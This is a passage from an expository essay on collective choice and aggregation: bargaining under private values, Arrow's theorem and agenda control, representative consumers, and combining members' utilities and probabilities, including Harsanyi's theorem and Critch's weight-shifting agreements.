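calculated from the reported values. If the result is negative, Bob pays Alice. Each then does best by being honest if the other is, and every beneficial sale takes place. Each expects to gain 1/12, or about 0.083, compared with about 0.070 from the sealed offers.

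Once they learn their values, Alice's expected gain is v²/2 − 1/12, which is negative if v is below about 0.41, so she would want to pull out. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out this weakness in d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet's general method for designing such contracts. Like the agreement about the million-dollar offers, the contract needs a way to hold people to a promise that has turned out badly for them.

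More traders also help, because each person's report then has less effect on the price. A procedure called trade reduction pairs the buyer with the highest value with the seller with the lowest cost, the next buyer with the next seller, and so on. It then cancels the least profitable of the worthwhile trades. The remaining buyers pay the cancelled buyer's value, and the remaining sellers receive the cancelled seller's cost, so nobody who trades can get a better price by lying. With k worthwhile trades, the procedure captures at least 1 − 1/k of the possible gains, according to *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (2026). That guaranteed share is 98 per cent with 50 trades but zero with one. A stock exchange can therefore come close to taking every gain, while two departments of a firm bargaining over one machine may not.

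Finally, the theorem depends on how people value money. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia show that two traders with private values can make every beneficial sale if they are sufficiently risk-averse, or if their wealth strongly enough affects how much they value the object. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough, even when each trader knows much less about the other's value than about their own.

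### A majority vote for a higher rent

Three business partners are choosing an office. Option w is a loft, and option z is the same loft at a higher rent. Options x and y are two other buildings. The partners rank them as follows:

| Partner | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | w | z | x | y |
| 2 | x | y | w | z |
| 3 | y | w | z | x |

The chair puts w against y, the winner against x, and the winner of that vote against z:

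1. y beats w, with the votes of partners 2 and 3.
2. x beats y, with the votes of partners 1 and 2.
3. z beats x, with the votes of partners 1 and 3.

The partners end up turning down a certain gain. They rent the loft at the higher price, although all three would prefer w, which would have given them the same loft for less money.

Majority voting also exposes the partners to a money pump. From z, they would vote unanimously to go back to w. If the chair takes $20 from the firm's account for each change of office, and every partner cares more about the office than about the fee, the firm can go from w to y, x, z and back to w, losing $80. If each partner had a veto, partner 1 would have blocked the first step.

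### Arrow's theorem

The trouble comes from a cycle, in which w beats z, z beats x, x beats y, and y beats w. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other methods of turning members' rankings into a group ranking have drawbacks of their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives five conditions that such a method might meet:

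- It works for every possible combination of members' rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties but never with a cycle.
- If every member prefers one option to another, the group ranks it higher.
- No member is a dictator, whose strict preferences the group always follows.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Arrow's theorem is that no method meets all five when there are more than two options. Majority voting fails the second condition.

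A group can still have a consistent ranking if it gives up one of the others. The Borda count, for example, gives each option 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third. In the office case, w gets 6 points, y gets 5, x gets 4 and z gets 3, so the partners would rent the loft at the lower price.

But the Borda count violates the last condition. Without z on the list, a first place would earn 2 points and a second place 1, and w, x and y would tie with 3 points each. Adding z, a more expensive version of the loft that nobody wants, makes the loft win. A partner who preferred x could make x win by adding a more expensive version of x instead. With the Borda count, the group would rank any fixed list consistently, but members could change its choice by adding options that nobody wants.

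Another way out is to let the group treat A as tied with B, and B as tied with C, without having to treat A as tied with C. Allan Gibbard showed that, if Arrow's other conditions hold, some set of members must then have vetoes. The group prefers one option to another if all of these members do, and never if any of them has the opposite preference. Vetoes like these made David and John miss out on pepperoni.

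Arrow's framework uses only rankings, so it leaves out how strongly members feel. Partners 1 and 3 might gladly pay partner 2 to accept the loft. But if they offered to compensate partner 2 for any loss, partner 2 would have a reason to exaggerate it, just as Bob had a reason to overstate the painting's value to him.

### How far an agenda can take a group

With only four options, the chair can do limited damage. The damage can be much worse when a group chooses amounts of two or more things, such as spending on roads and schools. Suppose each voter has an ideal budget and prefers budgets closer to it. The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed that a series of majority votes can then lead from any budget to any other, unless some budget can survive a vote against every other, which is rare. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*,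 extended the result to much more general preferences and noted that the final outcome can be worse for everybody than some alternative.

For example, suppose three council members have these ideal budgets, in millions of dollars:

- Ana wants 4 for roads and 4 for schools.
- Ben wants 8 for roads and 4 for schools.
- Cal wants 4 for roads and 8 for schools.

The current budget is 5 for each. The chair proposes four changes in turn, and each wins by two votes to one:

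| Vote | Roads | Schools | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.9 | 6.9 | Ben and Cal |
| 2 | 6.9 | 1.2 | Ana and Ben |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | Ana and Cal |
| 4 | 10.7 | 10.7 | Ben and Cal |

All three members would rather have kept the original budget. Each voted only for changes that brought the budget closer to their ideal, but the changes they opposed did them more harm than the changes they supported did them good.

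To get this result, the chair has to know everyone's preferences and persuade people to vote for tiny improvements. The proposals also have to swing back and forth. In the example, total spending goes from 10 to 13.8, 8.1, 2.4 and then 21.4. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, calculated how far one vote can move the outcome. They draw every line that has no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side, and then the smallest circle that touches all of these lines. One vote can move the outcome further from the circle's centre by at most twice the circle's radius. For this council, the radius is about 1.2, so a single vote can add at most about 2.3 to the distance from the centre. In larger groups, Feld and colleagues expect the circle to be small compared with the spread of opinion, so an extreme outcome would take many more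 votes to reach.

### Ways to keep a majority from choosing a worse option

Cycles cannot arise among an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed along a line so that each voter has a favourite and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. The median voter's favourite then beats every other option. The partners' preferences are not single-peaked, because each of w, x and y is some partner's least favourite of the three, and single-peaked preferences would never rank the middle option last. The council could also avoid cycles by voting on roads and schools separately, which would lead to 4 for each.

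Voters can also look ahead. Suppose the partners know one another's rankings and the full order of votes. If x reaches the last vote, it will lose to z, whereas y would beat z. Partner 2 therefore votes for y over x in the second round, despite preferring x, and y wins overall. No other option is better for all three. If everyone prefers w to z, then w beats every option that z beats, because anyone who likes z better than some option likes w better still. Feld and colleagues cite a theorem of Shepsle and Weingast which implies that voters who look ahead will then never move from w to z if the chair announces the full agenda in advance. A chair who reveals one proposal at a time can prevent them from planning ahead.

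The order of votes can protect a group without any planning. British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the status quo in the last vote. If the partners already rent the loft at the lower price, z faces w in that vote and loses unanimously. But if they currently rent building x, a chair who offers only z as a replacement will win by two votes to one, and w will never come up. The partners could prevent this by adding a last round in which anyone may propose a change, which passes only if nobody objects. One of them could then propose the same loft at the lower rent, and all three would agree. A last round would not work for Alice and Bob, because each would hold back in the earlier rounds to get a better price in the last one.

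## When total demand behaves like one consumer's

Unlike voters and bargainers, shoppers in a market usually don't try to reach a joint decision, but economists often treat their total purchases as the choice of a representative agent, an imagined single maximiser who buys exactly what the group buys. This treatment is accurate only if the group's total purchases, given prices and total income, could be those of one consistent consumer.

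### Moving money between two shoppers

Suppose Alice spends two-thirds of her money on peppers and a third on mushrooms, whatever they cost, and Bob does the reverse. Peppers and mushrooms cost $1 each. If Alice has $90 and Bob has $30, they buy 70 peppers and 50 mushrooms between them. If $60 then moves from Alice to Bob, they buy 50 peppers and 70 mushrooms. Prices and total income haven't changed, so a single consumer would have no reason to switch.

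In 1953, the economist W. M. Gorman worked out when such transfers never matter. Every member must spend an extra dollar in the same way. Oyama (2025), in *Aggregate Demand*, states the condition in terms of the highest utility that member i can reach with wealth w at prices p:

vᵢ(p, w) = aᵢ(p) + b(p) · w.

The term aᵢ can differ between members, but b must be the same for all of them. A standard identity then gives member i's purchases of a good with price pₖ:

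xᵢ = −(∂aᵢ/∂pₖ + w · ∂b/∂pₖ) / b.

Each member's wealth has the same multiplier, so the total depends only on the group's combined wealth.

A population meets Gorman's condition if everyone divides any budget in the same proportions, or if everyone spends every extra dollar on the same good. For example, if Alice always bought 10 mushrooms, Bob always bought 20, and both spent the rest on peppers, moving money between them would not change their total demand as long as both could still afford their mushrooms. According to *Nonrepresentative Representative Consumers* (Jerison, 1997), the groups that satisfy the condition are extremely implausible.

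A representative is easier to find if each member's share of total income is fixed. Sandomirskiy and Ushchev (2024), in *The geometry of consumer preference aggregation*, study people with homothetic preferences, who divide a large budget in the same proportions as a small one. If their income shares are fixed, their total purchases always match those of one consumer. This consumer's preferences come from averaging the logarithms of what each member must pay for a fixed level of satisfaction, weighted by income. The representative therefore depends on how income is divided, spending 7/12 of the money on peppers when Alice has three-quarters of it and 5/12 when Bob does.

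### What consistent members do not guarantee

In most markets, income shares are not fixed, because people earn money by selling things whose prices change. Suppose Bob grows mushrooms and Alice grows peppers. Mushrooms rise to $1.25 while peppers stay at $1, and Alice has a bad harvest. Bob now has $105 to spend and Alice has $30, so they buy 55 peppers and 64 mushrooms. Compare this with the basket of 70 peppers and 50 mushrooms that they bought when Alice had $90 and Bob had $30:

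| Basket | Cost at old prices | Cost at new prices |
|---|---|---|
| Old: 70 peppers, 50 mushrooms | $120 | $132.50 |
| New: 55 peppers, 64 mushrooms | $119 | $135 |

On each occasion, the pair could have bought the other basket and had money left over. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, which rules out choosing X when Y is affordable and then choosing Y when X is affordable. A single consumer with stable tastes would satisfy the axiom. But the reversal does not let anyone use a money pump against Alice and Bob, because each can still refuse a bad trade.

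In the 1970s, Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed how irregular total demand can be. Their results concern excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, sets out Debreu's version. Write down any excess demand function with these properties:

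- It has no sudden jumps as prices change.
- The value of what people want to buy equals the value of what they want to sell.
- Doubling every price changes nothing.

There is an economy of ordinary consumers, each with consistent preferences and a stock of goods, that has exactly that excess demand at all prices above a chosen minimum. The minimum can be as close to zero as one likes, and Debreu showed that this takes no more consumers than there are goods.

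Consistent choices by each consumer therefore guarantee very little about total demand. Total demand can violate the weak axiom, as Alice and Bob's did. Several sets of prices may balance supply and demand, and prices may not return to their old level after a disturbance.

Making the consumers more alike does not solve the problem. Mantel showed in 1976 that the result still holds if everyone has homothetic preferences. His finding is compatible with the representative that Sandomirskiy and Ushchev describe, because incomes move with prices in his setting. Kirman and Karl-Josef Koch showed in 1986 that the result holds even if everyone has identical preferences and nearly the same income. People with identical preferences can still fail Gorman's condition, because a slightly richer person may spend an extra dollar differently.

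These theorems establish what can happen but not how often it does. Differences between people can even make total demand better behaved than individual demand. Werner Hildenbrand found that if each income band contains a smaller proportion of people than the band below it, total demand for a good falls when its price rises, even if some individuals buy more. Kirman considers this income distribution unrealistic but the approach promising. Jerison notes that national spending figures rarely violate the axioms of revealed preference.

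### A representative with the same kind of utility function

Many economic models assume more than matching purchases. They give the representative the same type of utility function as the members, with some intermediate level of patience or caution. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, asked when this is legitimate. Let V(x; a) be the utility that a person with characteristic a gets from holding x. The representative, with characteristic ā, must satisfy

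Σ λᵢ V(xᵢ; aᵢ) = V(Σ λᵢ xᵢ; ā)

for every way of allocating goods, where the weights λᵢ add up to 1 and no member has all the weight. The left side is the members' average utility, and the right side is the representative's utility from the average holding.

Jackson and Yariv proved that this is possible only if V(x; a) = c · x + h(a), so an extra unit is worth the same to everyone, however much they already have. To see why, suppose two people each get utility √x from x peppers. If one has 4 peppers and the other has none, their average utility is 1. If each has 2, it is about 1.41. The average holding is 2 in both cases, so a representative who sees only averages must treat them alike, even though average utility differs.

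When members share a good, it no longer matters who holds it, but a weighted sum of their utilities often still isn't of the same type as the originals, even for many common utility functions. In one of Jackson and Yariv's examples, each member's relative risk aversion stays constant as the reward grows, but some members are more risk-averse than others. The weighted sum has a relative risk aversion that changes with the size of the reward, so it isn't of the same type as any member's utility.

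The theorem does not cover other kinds of representative. When Alice and Bob have fixed shares of income, their total purchases match one consumer's exactly, although neither has a linear utility function. The theorem also does not cover a utility function that depends on who holds what, the kind Soares proposed for markets.

### A representative whom every member opposes

A representative consumer can match a group's total purchases exactly and still have preferences that conflict with those of its members. Kirman reports an example that Michael Jerison constructed in 1984, in which two people receive fixed shares of total income. Their total purchases match those of a single consumer who prefers situation A to situation B, even though both people prefer B to A.

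The disagreement can be large. In an example from Jerison's 1997 paper, the price of one good doubles for two people with equal incomes. Each would need 75 per cent more income to be as well off as before, but their representative consumer would need only about 12 per cent more. If both people's incomes rose by 40 per cent when the price doubled, the representative would be better off, but both people would be worse off.

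The discrepancy builds up gradually. We can calculate how much extra income the representative needs by raising the price in tiny steps. At each step, we add enough income to cover the extra cost of what the pair is then buying, and split it equally. One person starts out buying slightly more of the good than the other, so an equal share leaves that person a little short. In Jerison's example, each person has unusual preferences and cuts back sharply on the good if even slightly worse off than at the start. The first person's cutback makes the next addition smaller, which leaves the other person short as well. Soon both are buying very little of the good, so further price rises add almost nothing to the extra income the representative is calculated to need.

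Suppose the representative consumer could have afforded, with money left over, everything the group buys in another situation. Then at least one member prefers the present situation. Every member can disagree with the representative only when the representative's preference depends on a chain of comparisons, like the many small steps in the price rise.

Jerison also argues that the disagreement is usually small. In the 1984 example, a payment of less than 0.5 per cent of total income would bring the representative into agreement with the members. The 1997 example depends on a good that both people buy less of as they get richer. If members have fixed income shares and buy more of every good as they get richer, large disagreements cannot occur with the price changes that economists usually study. If the representative always spends half its income on each of two goods, doubling one price produces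 a discrepancy of at most about 6 per cent.

Even so, a government or manager who used the representative consumer's utility function to choose a policy could reject an option that every member of the group prefers. So a group's consistent purchases are weak evidence that it takes the gains its members want.

### Wealth as a hidden state

Total demand also depends on who owns what. *Why Subagents?* treats the distribution of wealth as a hidden state of the market, and Soares's dialogue illustrates this with peppers and mushrooms. Alice's and Bob's ratios of peppers to mushrooms are swapped in the published version. With the correct holdings, both would refuse the dialogue's offer of only 2.5 peppers per mushroom, because the market rate is 3.

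In the dialogue, Alice has the utility function log₁₀(p) + log₁₀₀(m) and Bob has log₁₀₀(p) + log₁₀(m), where p is the number of peppers a person has and m the number of mushrooms. Alice therefore accepts a trade if it raises p²m, and Bob accepts one if it raises pm². With these functions, Alice spends two-thirds of her money on peppers and Bob spends a third, as described earlier.

One more mushroom is worth p/(2m) peppers to Alice and 2p/m peppers to Bob, where p and m are the numbers of peppers and mushrooms each person has. When Alice has 6 peppers for each mushroom and Bob has 1.5, neither wants to trade further at a price of 3 peppers per mushroom. An outsider now offers 60,000 peppers for 10,000 mushrooms.

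**Alice owns nearly everything.** She has 120,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and Bob has 1.5 peppers and 1 mushroom. The trade would multiply her peppers by 1.5 and halve her mushrooms. This would multiply p²m by 1.5² × 0.5 = 1.125, so she accepts the trade, and the market does too.

**Bob owns nearly everything.** He has 30,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms, and Alice has 6 peppers and 1 mushroom. The trade would triple his peppers and halve his mushrooms, multiplying pm² by 3 × 0.5² = 0.75, so he refuses. Alice has too few mushrooms to make the trade herself.

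The market price is the same in both cases, so the price alone isn't enough to predict whether a market will accept the offer. But the two markets also own different totals, and a single consumer might sensibly accept the offer with 120,000 peppers and refuse it with 30,000, so a stricter test keeps the totals the same.

Suppose the market owns 60,000 peppers and 20,000 mushrooms. A mushroom is worth 1.5 peppers if Alice owns nearly all of both goods, and 6 if Bob does. At a price of 3 peppers, the market will therefore sell a mushroom but not buy one in Alice's case, and buy but not sell in Bob's. The totals are the same in both cases, so no utility function over the totals can produce both sets of choices.

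Members' own choices can create different distributions. If an outsider overpays for some mushrooms, Alice and Bob can divide the profit in different ways. The totals will be the same, but the more Bob receives, the more the market will value its next mushroom. The market's later choices therefore depend on how its members divided the profit.

An outsider could buy a mushroom from Alice's market for 2 peppers and, after an inheritance had moved the wealth to Bob, sell it back for 5. The market would then have the same number of mushrooms and 3 fewer peppers, which can look like a sure loss to someone who counts only totals. But Alice was glad to sell at 2 and Bob to buy at 5.

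Even the full distribution of wealth may not determine market prices. In *Monodromy of Walrasian Equilibrium Prices*, Loi and Matta (2026) construct an economy in which several sets of prices balance supply and demand. They gradually move goods between three people, then return everything to its original owner, keeping preferences and the total amount of each good fixed. At each small step, they choose the market-balancing prices nearest to the previous ones. When everyone has their original goods back, the prices can differ from those at the start. This can happen with three or more goods but not with two. Loi and Matta stress that this procedure is mathematical and does not describe how real markets adjust. But an economist who predicts prices this way may have to specify how goods changed hands as well as who ended up with them.

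### Whether a market has preferences over who gets what

If a market's preferences can depend on who owns what, as Soares argues, then buying at 5 after selling at 2 is consistent. The market's utility function would then have to rank allocations, which are lists of what each person owns.

A weighted sum of the members' utilities is a natural candidate for such a function. An allocation is efficient if no reallocation would help one member without hurting another. When members' utility functions are concave, so that each extra unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before, every efficient allocation maximises some weighted sum of their utilities. A market that trades until no mutually beneficial exchange remains therefore looks, at that moment, like a single maximiser.

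The difficulty is where the weights come from. Measure Alice's utility as 2 ln p + ln m and Bob's as ln p + 2 ln m. With these functions, a small increase in someone's wealth W raises their utility by 3/W per unit of wealth. At a maximum, moving wealth between Alice and Bob cannot raise the weighted sum, so

λ_A · 3/W_A = λ_B · 3/W_B, which gives λ_A/λ_B = W_A/W_B.

Each person's weight is proportional to their wealth. In the market that Alice dominates, her goods are worth 180,000 peppers at the market price and Bob's are worth 4.5, so her utility counts 40,000 times as much as his. In the market that Bob dominates, his counts 10,000 times as much as hers. A maximiser that kept equal weights would transfer goods from the richer person to the poorer one, and the richer person would veto the transfer.

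The weights can change even if nobody gives anything away. Suppose Alice owns 120 peppers, Bob owns 60 mushrooms, and they are about to trade in a large outside market where a mushroom will cost either 1 pepper or 4, with equal probability. Alice has twice Bob's wealth and twice his weight at the lower price, but half his wealth and half his weight at the higher price, so no fixed set of weights describes the pair at both prices.

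A contract can fix this. Before they learn the price, Alice and Bob could agree to pool their goods and divide the value equally:

| Price of a mushroom | Alice's wealth alone | Bob's wealth alone | Each person's wealth with the contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 pepper | 120 | 60 | 90 |
| 4 peppers | 120 | 240 | 180 |

With logarithmic utilities and equal chances, each person maximises the product of their two possible wealth levels. The contract raises this product from 14,400 to 16,200 for both of them, which is worth as much as a guaranteed 6 per cent increase in wealth. Their weights are now equal at either price, and they always spend half of their joint wealth on peppers.

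The same method works for other preferences, although the members' income shares may then need to change with prices. Oyama proves that if a group always divides its money to maximise one fixed function of its members' utilities, its total purchases are those of a single consumer. This consumer values a basket by the best result the group could get from sharing it. No affordable basket can beat the group's actual purchases, because any way of sharing a basket corresponds to a division of the money, and the group has already chosen the best division. The economist Paul Samuelson used a similar argument in 1956 to explain how a family might behave like one consumer. If the function rises whenever any member's utility rises, the single consumer will never oppose a change that everyone in the group wants.

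Consistent total demand does not prove that a group divides its income to maximise a social welfare function. Jerison (2023) shows in *Social welfare and the unrepresentative representative consumer* that a representative consumer can exist even when the division of income maximises no such function.

The pooling contract has the same weakness as the agreement about the million-dollar offers. Once Alice and Bob learn the price, one of them would gain by breaking the contract. Bob would save goods worth 60 peppers at the higher price, and Alice would save 30 peppers at the lower one. Either could also gain by hiding part of the harvest.

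Wentworth and Lorell's alternative title for *Why Not Subagents?* was "Complete Markets Have Complete Preferences". Their contracts would keep the weights constant across a whole market only if the terms covered every event that could change the members' relative wealth. A couple with a joint bank account may come close to this without a written contract. Traders on an exchange have no such agreement with most of the people they deal with, or with those who will join next year, so each large change in prices shifts the market's weights.

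## Groups whose members differ over risks and probabilities

The pooling contract gave Alice and Bob fixed weights partly because they agreed that the two prices were equally likely. People who take risks together often disagree about the odds, and a group of consistent people may then have to choose between doing what they all prefer and avoiding a sure loss. Members can also differ in how much risk they will accept, but this matters less if they can divide each gamble as they like.

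### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi worked out what utility function a group must have if it respects its members' unanimous wishes. Suppose the members and the group all maximise expected utility with the same probabilities, and the group counts two options as equally good whenever every member does. Apart from a constant that affects no choices, the group's utility from an outcome o is then

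U(o) = w₁u₁(o) + w₂u₂(o) + … + wₙuₙ(o).

If the group also prefers any option that some members prefer and none opposes, the weights can all be positive.

An example shows why the formula has to be a sum. Ann and Bob are choosing how to spend an evening. A concert gives Ann a utility of 1 and Bob 0, a football match gives Ann 0 and Bob 1, and a film gives each of them ½. Tossing a fair coin between the concert and the match also gives each an expected utility of ½. Both therefore find the toss as good as the film, and so must the group. The group's expected utility from the toss is the average of U(concert) and U(match), so U(film) must equal that average. The group therefore cannot value the film above that average on the grounds that it treats Ann and Bob equally.

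Harsanyi saw the theorem as a strong argument for utilitarianism, as Pivato and Tchouante (2024) recount in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*. But the theorem does not determine what the weights should be, and a utility function that predicts someone's choices between gambles may not measure that person's well-being.

Shared probabilities also protect the group from a sure loss. If every member expects to gain from a project, the expected change in the weighted sum of their utilities is positive, so that sum must rise in at least one possible outcome.

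### A project that both members want

Suppose Ann thinks a new law has a 0.9 chance of passing, and Bob thinks the chance is 0.1. They can invest in a project with these effects on their utilities:

| | Law passes | Law fails | Own expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | −2 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 |
| Bob | −2 | 1 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 |
| Sum | −1 | −1 | |

Both want the project, yet it lowers the sum of their utilities whatever happens. A group that maximises this sum would have to refuse it, whatever probability it assigned to the law. With unequal weights, the project still lowers the weighted sum in both cases, as long as each member's weight is less than twice the other's.

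If the figures are thousands of dollars, and Ann and Bob care only about their average winnings, the project amounts to a $1,500 bet between them with a $500 fee for each. Whoever collects the fees makes $1,000 without risk. Ann and Bob would do better to bet with each other directly, since each would then expect to gain $1,200. The conflict is hardest to escape when they can't bet directly and must accept or reject the project as it stands.

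### The impossibility theorems

Giving Ann a much larger weight would let the group accept the project by using a probability close to hers, but it would not resolve the conflict over projects that affect only one member. If the group respects Ann's wishes whenever Bob is unaffected, it has to rank her private gambles on the law as she does, which requires a group probability of 0.9. Respecting Bob's wishes about his private gambles requires 0.1. The group cannot use both probabilities, so it must ignore one member.

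Economists and statisticians have proved several versions of this result. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) considered procedures that derive a group's probabilities from its members' probabilities alone, and its utilities from their utilities alone. They showed that if such a procedure adopts any probability that all members share, and never chooses an option when another would be better for everyone, one member must dictate the group's beliefs.

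Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish dropped the requirement to combine beliefs and values separately. They proved in 1989 that if two expected-utility maximisers differ in both their probabilities and utilities, the only compromises that respect their shared strict preferences are to follow one or the other. In *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation* (1995), Mongin extended the analysis to larger groups. He found that weak forms of respect for unanimity make one member a dictator, while the stronger form, which also requires the group to follow one member's preference when the others are indifferent, leaves no solution.

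Mongin's theorems apply only when no member's probabilities or utilities are a mixture of other members'. Partners who own equal shares of a firm and care only about its expected profit, for example, have identical utilities, so the theorems don't apply to them. They could choose projects using the average of their probabilities, because a project that raises expected profit by every partner's estimate also raises it by the average estimate.

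Another possible escape is to let the value of an outcome depend on what else happens, as Nau's theorem allows. Ann and Bob's group could then add up their own expectations and value the project at 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. Grouping the same numbers by event gives

law passes: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 0.7,

law fails: 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 1 = 0.7.

The group behaves as if Ann's welfare mattered nine times as much as Bob's when the law passes, and a ninth as much when it fails.

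In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, Mongin shows that the impossibility disappears if utilities can depend on events without restriction. But nobody can then infer the group's probabilities from its choices, because a high probability and a high utility have the same effect on them. If further conditions separate the two, impossibility results return in a more limited form. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1991) likewise finds that two people can compromise only under very restrictive conditions. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves another impossibility theorem, even for groups that need not have a single probability for each event.

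### Agreement for conflicting reasons

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), written in 1997, Mongin argues that groups should not always respect unanimity, because agreement on a choice has no special authority if people hold conflicting reasons for it. For example, Ann may want a project because she expects a law to pass, while Bob wants it because he expects the law to fail. Mongin calls this spurious unanimity. Neither person has to be irrational, since each may have good reasons.

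Voting rules can win support in the same way. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), supporters and opponents of an amendment both back a two-thirds rule because each camp thinks it has more than two-thirds of the voters. According to *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025), people may also reach spurious agreement when they start from the same range of possible probabilities.

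Mongin's argument is about what a policymaker or moral observer should prefer on a group's behalf. It gives Ann and Bob no reason to turn the project down. If they need only each other's consent, they will probably go ahead, and an observer who models them as maximising the sum of their utilities will predict the wrong choice.

In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler proposed that a group must respect unanimity only when its members agree on the probabilities of all the events that matter to the choice. They proved that a group that follows this rule must use a weighted sum of its members' utilities and a weighted average of their probabilities. With equal weights, Ann and Bob's group would give the law a probability of 0.5 and refuse the project.

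### Averaging beliefs without inviting a sure loss

Ordinary averages cause trouble when new information arrives. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, illustrates this with two gentlemen who are considering a duel. The first will win if he is stronger, and the second will win if he is stronger or has a better weapon. The table gives their probabilities and two ways to combine them, rounded to two decimal places:

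| | First is stronger | Second is stronger | Second has a better weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Second gentleman | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Ordinary average | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Geometric average | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.37 |

Suppose both then learn that the weapons are equal. The first gentleman now gives himself a 0.94 chance of being stronger, and the second gives him 0.50, so the new average is 0.72. But a group that started with the old averages and updated them correctly would reach 0.50/(0.50 + 0.10), or about 0.83.

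An outsider can exploit the difference to make the group lose money whatever happens. Suppose the group accepts any small bet that improves its average winnings. Before the news, it will pay $83 for a ticket that pays $100 if the first gentleman is stronger, with a refund if the second has a better weapon. The outsider also offers the group $5 if the weapons are equal, in return for $7 if they aren't. The group accepts because it thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the weapons are equal. If they are, it sells the ticket back for $73, losing $10 on the ticket and winning $5 on the side bet, for a net loss of $5. If they aren't, it gets its refund and loses $7 on the side bet.

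Geometric averaging prevents this. With equal weights, the group takes the square root of the product of the two probabilities for each state, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Ruling out a state multiplies each gentleman's remaining probabilities by a constant, and rescaling removes these constants. The group's probability that the first gentleman is stronger, given that the weapons are equal, is therefore about 0.80 both before and after the news.

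Dietrich proved that this is essentially the only solution when there are at least three possible states. The group must combine utilities by a weighted sum and probabilities by a weighted geometric average if it is to update correctly, change its preferences smoothly as members' preferences change, and respect unanimity when members agree on all probabilities. The group may still overrule all its members, as it does before the news, when both gentlemen want to fight and the group does not.

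Geometric averages can also preserve information that ordinary averages lose. Suppose a coin is in one of three boxes. Ann knows only that box 3 is empty, and Bob knows only that box 2 is empty. Each gives box 1 a probability of ½, so each would accept a bet that pays $3 if the coin is somewhere else and costs $2 if it is in box 1. If they pooled their information, they would know that the coin is in box 1 and that each would lose $2. The ordinary average for box 1 is still ½, but the geometric average is 1, because it gives probability 0 to any box that either person has ruled out. This is an advantage only if members are right about what they rule out, since a box that one person wrongly rules out gets probability 0 for the whole group.

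Pivato and Tchouante prefer not to settle a group's beliefs and values with the same theorem. They argue that how much weight each member deserves is an ethical question, while the chance that a law will pass is a factual one. They require the group to follow its members' unanimous preferences only for gambles on events to which people with very different beliefs assign almost the same probability. For example, two forecasters may disagree about tomorrow's temperature but both give each possible digit in its sixth decimal place a probability of about one-tenth. This condition is enough to show that the group must maximise a weighted sum of its members' utilities, but it leaves open which probabilities the group should use.

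### Agreements that shift weight to the better forecaster

Members who write their own contract have no reason to settle on a single set of probabilities. They can bet on their disagreement by giving more influence to whoever turns out to be right. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) shows how an efficient agreement does this. The paper is about a machine that acts for two owners, but the mathematics applies to anyone who carries out a joint policy.

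In Critch's example, Ann and Bob are about to receive a cake. For each of them, a whole cake is worth 30, half a cake 20 and no cake 0. Neither cares about the colour itself, but Ann is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green. If they agree to split it, each gets 20. If they agree that Ann will have all of it if it looks red and Bob all of it if it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

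No fixed weights can produce this agreement. If Ann's share of the total weight is between one-third and two-thirds, maximising the weighted sum means splitting the cake. If her share is larger, she gets all of it whatever its colour, and if it is smaller, Bob does. Critch proved that an efficient policy must instead multiply each person's starting weight by the probability that person gave to what has since happened:

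Ann's weight : Bob's weight = w_A · P_A(observations) : w_B · P_B(observations).

With equal starting weights, a red cake changes the ratio to 9 to 1, so Ann gets it all.

When people disagree less, the weights shift more gradually. Suppose two cakes come out of the oven, one for display and one to eat. Ann gives each a 60 per cent chance of looking red, Bob gives each a 40 per cent chance, and both think the colours are independent. After one red cake, the weights are 3 to 2 in Ann's favour, and splitting is still best. After two, they are 9 to 4, and Ann gets the whole cake. If Bob likewise gets the whole cake after two green ones, and they split it when the colours differ, each expects 0.36 × 30 + 0.48 × 20 = 20.4, slightly more than the 20 from always splitting.

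Harsanyi's formula is the special case in which members share the same probabilities. Every observation then multiplies their weights by the same amount, so the ratio between the weights never changes.

From the start, the group's policy is that of a single expected-utility maximiser with unusual beliefs. The group acts as if a hidden coin toss had determined whether Ann or Bob is right about both the world and what matters. An outsider who saw only the later decisions would think that the group's values had changed. This is the same group that valued the project at 1.4 by letting the law change how much each member counts.

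In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) suggest that contracts, treaties and joint ventures could use the same principle. The principle requires members to know one another's beliefs and still disagree. If Bob has seen something that Ann hasn't, she may want to learn from him before betting against him. Members may also gain by misreporting their beliefs, and any member whose weight falls will want to renegotiate. Many partnerships keep fixed shares, and if their members disagree about the future, they may be passing up an arrangement that they would all expect to gain from.

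### When the members of a syndicate share one utility function

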